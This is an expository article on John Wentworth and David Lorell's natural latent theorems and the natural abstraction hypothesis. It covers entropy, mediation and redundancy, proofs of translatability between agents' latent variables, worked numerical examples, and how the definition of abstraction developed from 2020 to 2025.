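# Natural latents: the theorems, and whether they can found a theory of abstraction

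## The question of shared concepts, and the information theory needed to state it

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several parts of the world have in common and whose value an observer could work out from any one of those parts alone. Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, their molecules are otherwise unrelated, and measuring either chunk gives that temperature. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), have proved theorems about such variables since 2023. The most complete statement is *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which addresses when one agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into those of another. The other agent might be a person from a different culture, an AI system, or a future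 physicist. Scientists would also like to know which concepts will survive the next theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

### Same predictions, different concepts

A probabilistic model contains observables, the parts of the world it makes predictions about, and usually also latents, the variables the modeller adds to explain the observables. For example, the flips of a coin are observables and its bias is a latent. Nobody sees a latent directly, so two models can assign the same probability to every possible observation and still contain quite different latents.

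Wentworth and Lorell call this the problem of indeterminacy and trace it to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Philosophers more often call it underdetermination, and keep "indeterminacy" for Quine's related thesis about translation between languages. Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) considers the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it but has the same observable consequences. In an example of Quine's that Johannesson (2022) discusses in *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis*, someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new text contradicts the old one, but Quine did not count it as a genuine rival because only the terminology has changed. A rival was genuine only if no reinterpretation of its predicates, "however devious", could reconcile it with the original. Quine left open whether such rivals always exist.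 Johannesson shows that, under several ways of making the terms precise, a genuine rival exists for every consistent theory whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list and which postulates infinitely many theoretical entities.

Although the rivals exist, ordinary life suggests that people mostly do not hold them. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every logically possible meaning. Suppose a room contains thirty objects and a new word could refer to any subset of them. That makes 2³⁰ candidate meanings, about a billion, and each time an adult confirms or denies that the word applies to an object, the list shrinks by half. The child would need to be told about all thirty objects. Since real children need far fewer examples, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before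 they hear the word.

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposes that people generalize a word from one or a few examples by combining prior knowledge of plausible meanings with the statistics of the examples, and tests this account in three experiments with adults and children. In another paper, Xu and Tenenbaum report two experiments in which three- and four-year-olds learned words at different levels of a hierarchy of categories, and the results also fit Bayesian inference. The experiments support the view that learners start from a short list of meanings, but they don't show where the list comes from. Because human brains are much alike, people might share a list that reflects their brains more than the world.

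There is also evidence that people share fewer concepts than they think. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used similarity ratings and feature judgements for a variety of words to estimate how many versions of each concept exist in the population. It found at least ten to thirty variants of meaning for even common nouns, and a strong tendency for people to assume wrongly that others have the same variant as they do. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on concepts at all. If so, successful conversation is weaker evidence for shared concepts than it seems. However, picking one variant out of thirty takes only about five yes-or-no answers, whereas the child in the room of thirty objects needed thirty. Variation on that scale is stronger evidence against the idea that everyone has the identical concept than against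 the idea that everyone draws on a limited stock.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth proposes that this limited stock of concepts comes from the world. In 2021 he announced a project to test this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, and divided the hypothesis into three claims.

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

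Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. One could simulate a physical system in detail, compute which information about one region helps to predict distant regions, count its dimensions, and then check whether it matches anything people have a word for. In a set of slides, Wentworth also argues indirectly for abstractability, on the grounds that something like it must hold fairly often for science to work the way it does. Convergence is the more mathematical claim. One might hope to prove that every learner of a certain kind, in a certain kind of environment, ends up with the same summaries, although Wentworth expected that experiments would be needed first to find out which theorems to aim for.

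Abstractability could be true and convergence false if low-dimensional summaries were abundant but each kind of mind settled on a different one. Convergence is also a claim about a system's internal structure. When a reader proposed testing it by checking whether different systems arrive at the same predictions and recommendations, Wentworth answered that this would miss the point, because systems can behave identically and have very different internal structures. This is Quine's problem again, and it explains why a theory of shared concepts has to be about latents.

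The hypothesis matters for AI alignment because any specification of what people want has to refer to the things they care about, which are trees, cars and other people rather than configurations of particles. If the hypothesis holds, an advanced AI system will have concepts of roughly the same things, and its designers can hope to find and use those concepts. The hypothesis does not settle whether the system would also care about what people care about.

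### Entropy, information and divergence

All the quantities in the theorems are measured in bits. Most of them go back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and one of Shannon's small examples can illustrate them all.

A *random variable* is a quantity with a set of possible values and a probability for each. Let X1 and X2 be random variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and that agree 99% of the time. The pair is 00 or 11 with probability 0.495 each, and 01 or 10 with probability 0.005 each. In Shannon's example, X1 is a digit sent over a noisy line and X2 is the digit received.

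*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a variable, as the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to pin down its value:

H(X) = −Σ P[x] log₂ P[x]

Each digit has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. *Conditional entropy*, H(X2|X1), is the average uncertainty about X2 that remains for someone who knows X1. In the example it is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or about 0.08 bits, and by symmetry H(X1|X2) is the same. H(X2|X1) is zero exactly when X1 determines X2, so "X1 nearly determines X2" can be defined to mean that H(X2|X1) is small.

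If a line carries 1000 binary digits a second and 1% of them arrive wrong, it loses about 8% of the information. Shannon's explanation is that the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The loss is the conditional entropy, here 81 bits a second, so 919 bits a second get through. Shannon proved that someone who could see both ends would have to send 81 bits a second over a separate channel for the receiver to correct practically all the errors. The number of correct digits, 990 a second, overstates what gets through. By that measure, a line whose output has nothing to do with its input would transmit 500 bits a second, because half the digits would match by chance, though it actually transmits none.

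That remainder, per digit, is the *mutual information* of the two variables. It has several equivalent forms:

I(X1; X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1, X2)

The joint entropy H(X1, X2) is about 1.08 bits, so both forms give 0.92 bits. Shannon described the second form as, in a sense, the number of bits common to the two variables.

Two variables are independent when their mutual information is zero. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable Λ when, for someone who already knows Λ, learning one of them is no further help in predicting the other:

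P[x1, x2 | λ] = P[x1 | λ] · P[x2 | λ]

The example shows this if X1 and X2 are copies of a hidden digit Λ, made by two clerks who each independently make an error about once in 200 digits. The copies agree 99% of the time, as required, but anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one copy by looking at the other.

*Relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly a distribution Q does as a stand-in for the true distribution P:

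D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log₂ (P[x] / Q[x])

If Q treats X1 and X2 as independent fair digits, the divergence is 0.92 bits. This equals their mutual information, because mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one in which the variables are independent. The divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. For example, if Q has the two digits always equal, it rules out their differing, which happens once in a hundred cases.

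Wentworth and Lorell use relative entropy to measure how far a condition is from holding exactly. They take the true distribution, construct the distribution that the condition would imply, and call any upper bound on the divergence between them an approximation error, ε. To avoid the infinite penalty, they express "X determines Y" as "two identical copies of Y are independent given X", which is true only if X leaves no uncertainty about Y. The divergence then reduces to H(Y|X). In the example, "X1 and X2 are independent" has an error of 0.92 bits and "X1 determines X2" has an error of 0.08 bits.

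### Two models of the same two bits

These quantities let us state the problem of shared concepts mathematically. Wentworth and Lorell call the agents Alice and Bob. Alice believes in the hidden digit and the two clerks. Bob believes that X1 is the original and X2 is a copy that goes wrong once in 100 digits, and his latent includes both the original digit and whether the copying failed. They assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe, so no amount of data about X1 and X2 will settle which of them is right.

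Bob's latent almost determines Alice's. It fixes both observables, and when they agree, Alice's hidden digit almost certainly has the same value. They disagree in one case in 100, and the digit is then equally likely to be either value, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty. So on average, Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.01 bits of Alice's undetermined. Alice's latent leaves about 0.09 bits of Bob's undetermined, because Bob keeps track of copying errors that Alice treats as noise.

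Alice might encounter models other than Bob's, so Wentworth and Lorell want a condition under which she can be sure that her latent is a function of the other agent's, exactly or nearly, whatever that other latent may be. This is similar to Quine's test of reinterpreting predicates, but they restrict the rival models. The other agent must make the same predictions about the observables, and its latent must fully explain the dependence between them, meaning that the observables are independent given the latent. Johannesson's rivals are theories written in formal logic and face no such requirement, so his theorem and a guarantee of translation can both be true.

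### Who does the work, and where it appears

Daniel Filan introduced Wentworth as an independent researcher in a May 2022 podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. By then Wentworth had been writing about abstraction for some years, mostly on the web forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Lorell is his co-author on the theorems about natural latents. Their September 2025 preprint acknowledges funding from the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and lists their LessWrong profiles instead of university affiliations. Much of the evidence on this subject is therefore in forum posts, and much of the criticism is in the comments beneath them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full time.

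Opinions of the work differ. Wentworth and Lorell present it as a first mathematical foothold on questions that had none. Some critics reply that information theorists had the essentials decades ago, in their work on common information, or that the theorems establish too little. The review *Natural Abstractions* formally proves several of Wentworth's earlier results but also criticizes the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Others doubt that abstractions belong to the world independently of the observer. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) attributes the convergence of current AI systems to the human-scale data on which they learn, while *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) likens this convergence to convergent evolution, which is real but contingent on similar pressures. Formal rivals include Sam Eisenstat's condensation, which looks for a separate latent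 for each set of observables that share something, and causal abstraction, which relates detailed and simplified models through the effects of interventions. Proof or experiment could settle some of the open questions, above all whether the theorems remain useful when their conditions hold only roughly, how often natural latents exist, and whether neural networks represent them. The history of the information bottleneck, an earlier attempt to explain deep learning through information theory, is relevant to how much to expect from the answers.

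## What the natural latent theorems say and how they are proved

Alice wants a latent that is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if her latent meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They also prove that no other latent that fully explains the observables has it. The guarantee follows from a single inequality, which takes a few lines to prove. They prove the converse by considering two particular latents that Bob could use.

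### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ *mediates* between X1 and X2 if the observables are independent given Λ. Rolls of a die of unknown bias are the usual example. Early rolls help to predict later ones only because they carry information about the bias. When mediation holds only roughly, its approximation error works out as the conditional mutual information

I(X1; X2 | Λ),

the number of bits that X1 gives about X2 to someone who already knows Λ.

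A latent Λ′ is a *redund* if each observable determines it, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. For example, if the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bike, the bike's colour is a redund to the extent that any one patch reveals it. The errors are the conditional entropies H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2), which measure how uncertain the colour remains after seeing only one patch.

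Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. In a gas at equilibrium, the complete microscopic state of one chunk mediates between that chunk and any other, because knowing it leaves nothing to learn about the first chunk. But no measurement of the second chunk could recover that state. Whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, an example from a 2023 post by Wentworth and Lorell, can be determined from either chunk but does not mediate between them. Two chunks above 50 °C might both be at 60 °C or both at 90 °C, so they still carry information about each other. The temperature itself satisfies both conditions to a very good approximation, which makes it a natural latent.

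As before, "X determines Y" means that H(Y|X) is zero or close to it. A post of July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, leaves open whether this implies other senses of the phrase, such as that some function of X equals Y with high probability. It does imply that one, because by a standard inequality the best guess at Y from X is wrong with probability at most H(Y|X)/2. If H(Y|X) is 0.06 bits, for example, the chance of error is at most 3%. The converse is false. If Y is 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and otherwise takes one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely values, then guessing 0 is right 99% of the time, but Y has an entropy of about 10 bits.

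### Stochastic latents and weak redundancy

Latents whose value each observable fixes, exactly or nearly, are *deterministic* natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's original definition, from 2023, was weaker. A *stochastic* natural latent needs only small values of

I(X1; X2 | Λ), I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2).

This means Λ mediates between the observables, and someone who has seen one observable learns nothing more about Λ from the other, although they may still be quite unsure what Λ is. *A visual guide to natural latents* presents the whole subject this way, in terms of mutual information, and notes that this is mathematically equivalent to Wentworth and Lorell's usual presentation.

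Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because X2 cannot supply more information about Λ than X1 left missing:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ H(Λ|X1).

The reverse is false. Any natural latent can be extended with a variable unrelated to the observables, such as the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033 (one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples). The extended latent still satisfies the stochastic conditions, because neither observable gives any information about the rainfall, but the observables don't determine its value.

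A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives a more everyday example. The temperature of a room affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose these two signs are independent given the temperature, and that once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin tells you nothing more about the temperature. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though you still don't know exactly what it is. The deterministic latent is coarser and records only whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another reader added that the example works only if the cutoff temperature for goose pimples is nearly the same as the cutoff for fog. The post tried to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of comparable quality does too. That proof failed, but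 a new one replaced it a year later.

The bias of a die counts as a deterministic natural latent only after rounding to a precision that the data support, because no finite number of rolls can determine all of its infinitely many digits. The rolls do determine the observed frequencies completely, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that the frequencies cannot replace the bias. Anyone who knows the exact count of each face and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll, so the rolls are dependent given the frequencies, although they are independent given the bias. This happens because the low-order digits of the frequencies, unlike the digits of the true bias, contain information about individual rolls.

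Redundancy can also be strong or weak, though the two differ only when there are more than two observables. Under strong redundancy, any one observable determines the latent. Under weak redundancy, the latent can be determined with any one observable left out. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weak form, under which the colour of a bike qualifies because it is still obvious when one pixel is hidden. A thousand rolls of a die satisfy only the weak form, since any 999 of them give a good estimate of the bias but a single roll gives hardly any. The September 2025 paper requires strong redundancy but keeps the die example, which fits the new definition only after the regrouping that Wentworth and Lorell go on to recommend. They treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another, so that either one gives a good estimate of the bias. Regrouping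 also improves the error bounds, which for weak redundancy grow with the number of observables.

### Theorem 1: a mediator determines every redund

Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund over the same observables. Theorem 1 is that Λ determines Λ′, and its quantitative form is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between the observables X1 and X2. If information can travel between them only through the pipe, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

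The proof uses only standard facts about entropy. Someone who knows Λ has some uncertainty about Λ′, and learning X1 as well would remove part of it. By the definition of conditional mutual information,

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so a person who knows both Λ and X1 is no less certain of Λ′ than a person who knows X1 alone:

H(Λ′ | Λ, X1) ≤ H(Λ′|X1).

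That leaves I(Λ′; X1 | Λ). The pair (Λ′, X2) gives at least as much information about X1 as Λ′ does without X2. The chain rule for mutual information then divides what the pair gives into what X2 gives and what Λ′ adds to it:

I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X2; X1 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2).

Finally, X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than there is, and forgetting Λ can only add to the uncertainty:

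I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2) ≤ H(Λ′ | Λ, X2) ≤ H(Λ′|X2).

Together, these give the theorem. The inequality holds for any four variables with finite entropies; mediation and redundancy are needed only to make the right-hand side small. If both conditions hold exactly, the right-hand side is zero and Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on directly. They read each diagram as a claim about a distribution and measure its error by relative entropy, as before. The diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 represents mediation. The diagram Λ′ ← X1 → Λ′, which contains two copies of Λ′, represents the claim that X1 determines Λ′.

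The main tool in the proofs is the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose X determines Y to within ε bits, and a diagram containing X holds to within ε′ bits. If we add an extra copy of Y to the diagram, with an arrow only from X, the new diagram holds to within ε + ε′ bits. The added error is I(Y; Z | X), where Z is the other variables in the diagram, and this is at most H(Y|X).

To prove Theorem 1, they start from the mediation diagram and apply the lemma twice, hanging one copy of Λ′ from X1 and another from X2:

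Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, this diagram holds to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Dropping X1 and X2 from the description cannot increase a relative entropy, so the same error bound applies to the remaining diagram, Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, which means "Λ determines Λ′".

The diagrammatic method relies heavily on the fact that, with relative entropy, a diagram's total error is the sum of separate contributions from its variables. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's forum version asked whether other measures of distance between distributions would work, and was told that this additivity was the main thing to work around.

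A single observable would not be enough. Let X1 be a fair coin flip, let Λ′ be X1 itself, and let Λ be a constant. Λ mediates trivially, because there is no other observable for X1 to be independent of, and X1 determines Λ′. But Λ gives no information about Λ′. In the diagram, both copies of Λ′ would have to be attached to X1, and removing X1 would not leave Λ between them. Adding a second, independent flip X2 does not help, because X2 leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ′. The bound is then 1 bit, which equals H(Λ′|Λ). When there are many observables, the proof needs only two that determine the redund, so one can choose the pair with the smallest errors.

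### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent can play either role in Theorem 1. Let Λ now be a natural latent and M any mediator. Since Λ is a redund,

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2),

so every mediator determines Λ, which makes Λ the smallest mediator. Since Λ is also a mediator, every redund R satisfies

H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2),

so Λ determines every redund and is the largest of them. In the gas, for example, the full history of the molecules between two chunks makes the chunks independent, and so it must fix their temperature. Conversely, any fact that each chunk reveals separately, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C, must be a function of the temperature.

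It follows that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. In the exact case they are the same variable under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Stochastic natural latents are equivalent only in that they carry the same information about the observables, and each may also contain noise of its own.

Uniqueness also holds separately for minimal mediators and for maximal redunds. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as one that every other mediator nearly determines. If M and N are both minimal mediators, each nearly determines the other, because each is a mediator and the other is minimal. The same argument works for maximal redunds, which sometimes exist even when no natural latent does.

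The two models of the noisy digit show how tight the bounds are. Alice's hidden digit mediates exactly between the two copies, and each copy leaves about 0.046 bits of it undetermined. Bob's latent also mediates exactly, since it determines both copies, and each copy leaves about 0.08 bits of it undetermined. Both are therefore approximate natural latents. By Theorem 1, Bob's latent leaves at most 0.09 bits of Alice's undetermined, and Alice's leaves at most 0.16 bits of Bob's undetermined. The actual figures are 0.01 and 0.09 bits.

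### Theorem 2: guaranteed translatability

Alice's and Bob's models give the same distribution over the observables X1 and X2. Alice's model has a latent Λᴬ and Bob's has a latent Λᴮ, and each latent mediates between X1 and X2 in its own model. By Theorem 2, Λᴬ is a natural latent if and only if it is a function of each Λᴮ that Bob could have under these constraints.

The "if" half is the corollary about smallest mediators. Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

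For the "only if" half, suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use any mediator, and X1 itself is one, because learning X1 again doesn't help someone who already knows X1 to predict X2. Alice's guarantee covers this choice, so Λᴬ must be a function of X1. Bob could also have chosen X2, so Λᴬ must be a function of X2 as well. Λᴬ therefore satisfies redundancy, and it satisfied mediation from the start, so it is a natural latent.

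This argument works only because the guarantee covers all possible Bobs. A reader commenting on the paper pointed out that substituting X1 and X2 is invalid without "for all" in the statement. A guarantee about one particular Bob proves much less, because if his latent were the pair (X1, X2), he could reproduce any function of the observables, including many that are not natural latents.

The theorem also holds approximately. If each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of Alice's latent Λᴬ undetermined and Bob's latent has a mediation error of δ, then by Theorem 1 Bob's latent leaves at most δ + 2ε_red bits of Λᴬ undetermined. Conversely, if every exact mediator leaves at most η bits of Λᴬ undetermined, then the redundancy errors of Λᴬ are at most η, because X1 and X2 are exact mediators.

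The bound on H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent and the mediation of Bob's. It doesn't require Alice's latent to be a mediator, so any redund translates, even a constant, which contains no information. Mediation makes Alice's latent worth translating, because it ensures that the latent accounts for everything the observables share. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators guaranteed to translate, but redunds that are not mediators are guaranteed to translate too. Bob can compute Alice's latent from his own, but his may contain a great deal that she cannot recover from hers, unless his is also a natural latent.

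### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails was more common, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches of flips are X1 and X2, the mediator Λ is the bias, and the redund Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

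Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. X1 determines the median exactly, because Carol calculates the median from it. X2 determines it only approximately, since a coin that is close to fair may come up mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. To find the size of this error, let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads in the batches, and let n = 1000. Because Carol considers all biases equally likely, N2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1000. Given N2, the distribution of N1 is

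P[N1|N2] = (n+1)/(2n+1) · C(n, N1) · C(n, N2) / C(2n, N1+N2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For each N2, a short script adds up the probabilities for N1 below 500 and for N1 of 500 or more, and computes the entropy of the median from these totals. The average over all values of N2 is 0.058 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also give a rough check of this number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is therefore seriously in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of about 0.06. There the median is uncertain by roughly 1 bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits.

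With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the stated bound ε_med + 2ε_red guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of the median undetermined. This bound counts the redundancy error of 0.058 twice, although the error is zero for X1. The inequality in the previous proof keeps the errors separate and gives a tighter bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave this improvement as an exercise for the reader.

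The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is smaller still, at 0.041 bits. For a coin with bias p close to one half, the number of heads in 1,000 flips is approximately normal, with mean 1000p and standard deviation 15.8. The 0.041 figure comes from calculating the entropy of the median for each p and integrating numerically over p. The sharper bound, 0.058 bits, is larger by a factor of √2, or about 40%, because predicting the median from the other batch involves chance variation in both batches, which doubles the variance compared with predicting it from the bias. The stated bound is nearly three times the true value in this example.

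The median is a good redund but a poor mediator. By the same normal approximation, the two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information. The median accounts for 0.94 bits of this, and the batches still share about 2.9 bits given the median, because a coin that lands mostly heads may have a bias of 0.55 or 0.95. The total number of heads in all 2,000 flips is an even worse mediator. It has the same problem as observed frequencies: given the total, the count in one batch fixes the count in the other, and the mutual information of the batches rises to about 5.1 bits.

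### What the theorems assume

Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2. They can disagree about everything else, because the theorems concern only the observables they share. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but assume exact agreement about the observables.

The agents must also divide the observables the same way. Suppose two people each photograph the same two coins after a toss. If X1 is one person's pair of photographs and X2 is the other's, the natural latent is the result of both tosses, which is 2 bits. If instead X1 is both photographs of the first coin and X2 is both photographs of the second, then X1 and X2 are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. The photographs and their probabilities are the same in both cases. The theorems don't specify which division to use, and if Alice and Bob choose different ones, their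 latents may not match.

Mediation has to hold in both models. Bob's model of the noisy digit meets this condition only because his latent includes the original digit. If his latent included only whether the copying failed, then X1 and the latent together would determine X2. The mediation error would be 1 bit, and his latent would contain no information about Alice's hidden digit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover models in which the observables influence each other directly, without a latent that explains the connection.

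The least obvious assumption is that the two agents' latents have a joint distribution, without which H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) is undefined. Alice's model specifies how Λᴬ depends on the observables and Bob's specifies how Λᴮ does, but neither model specifies how the latents relate to each other once the observables are fixed. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that the latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always ensure this by replacing her latent with a fresh random sample from its distribution given the observables.

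Stochastic latents do need such an assumption. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips and let Λᴮ be another independent flip. Λᴮ mediates because X1 and X2 are independent given Λᴮ. Let Λᴬ be 1 if X1 and Λᴮ differ and 0 if they match. Taken alone, Λᴬ is also independent of both observables, so it satisfies the stochastic conditions. If the theorem applied, Λᴬ would add no information about the observables once Λᴮ was known. But together, Λᴬ and Λᴮ determine X1. Wentworth and Lorell mentioned interactions of this kind in 2023 as the reason for the extra condition. In the forum version of the September 2025 paper, they describe the resulting caveat as the main shortcoming of their earlier paper and the reason they rewrote it for deterministic latents.

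For deterministic latents the problem disappears. If Λᴬ is exactly a function of the observables, only one joint distribution is possible, because Bob's model gives the joint distribution of Λᴮ and the observables, and the observables determine Λᴬ. If Λᴬ is only approximately a function of the observables, several joint distributions are possible, but the inequality in Theorem 1 holds for all of them. The bound is also the same for all of them, because H(Λᴬ|X1) and H(Λᴬ|X2) depend only on Alice's model and I(X1; X2 | Λᴮ) depends only on Bob's.

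## How the definition of abstraction changed from 2020 to 2025

Wentworth first defined abstraction in terms of distance. The present definition is at least the fifth, and the theorems about natural latents apply to any two observables, however far apart they are.

### Information relevant far away

Most details of a thing matter only in its immediate surroundings. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer and wants to know what will appear on the screen can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, which make no difference more than a few microns away, and keep only the numbers that go in and come out. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2020) turns this into a definition. Each variable Xi in a model has a set of variables that count as nearby. An abstraction of Xi is a function f(Xi) that keeps all the information Xi carries about the variables outside that set:

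P[X_far | Xi] = P[X_far | f(Xi)]

A stricter version of the definition, meant for planning, also covers interventions. For example, any two routes out of San Francisco that reach the highway by noon should leave a driver with the same options in Los Angeles.

In another of Wentworth's examples, an astronomer predicting the Sun's path treats every other star as a point with a mass and a position. The effect of a star's shape on its pull is proportional to the square of the ratio of its radius to its distance, so for a star like the Sun four light years away it is at most a few parts in 10¹⁶. But the definition requires exact equality, and mass and position don't quite achieve it. A reader raised the more practical difficulty of row hammer, an attack on computer memory. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there, so electrical details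 that a programmer expects to ignore can change a program's result.

*Public Static* (2020) illustrates the same idea with a street map of New York, which leaves out potholes and building facades but can still be used to work out distances and routes. The slides of a talk, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, give some numerical support for the hope that such summaries are small. They list the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure the strength of each independent pattern of correlation. The largest is about 598,000, the next is 121 and the third is 0.19, so a single number captures nearly all of the correlation.

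The definition proved very hard to compute with. Wentworth explained in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update* (2021) that finding the distribution of some variables given others is intractable in general. Even writing down the answer can take exponential space, for example if it lists every possible state of the wood at one end of a chair for every possible state at the other end. He had a method that worked for linear systems and planned to extend it by treating other systems as approximately linear within small regions. The plan failed because of chaos. Uncertainty about how butterflies flap their wings, for example, wipes out most long-range information about hurricanes, and examining a small region doesn't show which information chaos will wipe out.

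### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) avoids computing the full distribution. It considers a series of nested shells around a region of a network where variables affect only their neighbours. Each shell is a Markov blanket, so everything inside it is independent of everything outside it, given the variables on the shell. Information about the first shell has to pass through each later shell in turn, like the message in a game of telephone. Wentworth claims that, in the long run, the only information that survives is carried by quantities that neighbouring shells have exactly in common.

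Leon Lang, who later co-wrote the review *Natural Abstractions*, gave a precise statement for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. For any n ≥ 1, the step from Mn to Mn+1 loses no information about M0, so that I(M0; Mn) = I(M0; Mn+1), if and only if there are functions fn and fn+1 such that

fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1,

P[M0 | Mn] = P[M0 | fn(Mn)] and P[M0 | Mn+1] = P[M0 | fn+1(Mn+1)].

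The proof starts from the fact that mutual information cannot grow along a chain. By the chain rule, the information that Mn and Mn+1 together give about M0 has two expansions:

I(M0; Mn) + I(M0; Mn+1 | Mn) = I(M0; Mn+1) + I(M0; Mn | Mn+1)

The second term on the left is zero, because Mn+1 depends on M0 only through Mn. The loss at each step is therefore I(M0; Mn | Mn+1), which is never negative. Since the remaining information can't fall below zero, it approaches a limit, and the losses shrink towards zero.

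If a step loses no information about M0, then knowing both shells gives the same distribution for M0 as knowing either one alone. So P[M0 | mn] = P[M0 | mn+1] for every pair of values that can occur together. This shared distribution is the conserved quantity. Each shell determines it, and it contains all the information either shell has about M0. Conversely, if a quantity with these properties exists, both shells give the same distribution for M0, and no information about M0 is lost.

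Suppose a binary digit is copied repeatedly, with a 1% chance of error each time. The first copy carries 0.92 bits of information about the original, the tenth 0.56 bits and the hundredth only 0.013 bits. If a whole message is copied this way and no digits are added or dropped, its length stays the same however many times it is copied. In a box of gas, the shells can be snapshots at successive times. Collisions scramble the molecules' individual motions, but energy, volume and the number of molecules stay the same, and physicists use these quantities to describe a gas.

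A quantity can also survive if it is conserved only in the limit. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in every cut. The average length of a generation preserves the original length better than any single string does. The nth generation has 2ⁿ strings, so its average differs from the previous generation's average by an error with variance σ²/2ⁿ. These variances add up to σ², so even after many generations the average is as good as a single measurement of the original string.

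Wentworth at first dropped the result about conserved information as a dead end because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. He returned to it two and a half months later while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets. He valued it because finding a conserved quantity means solving equations, which is usually easier than computing high-dimensional integrals.

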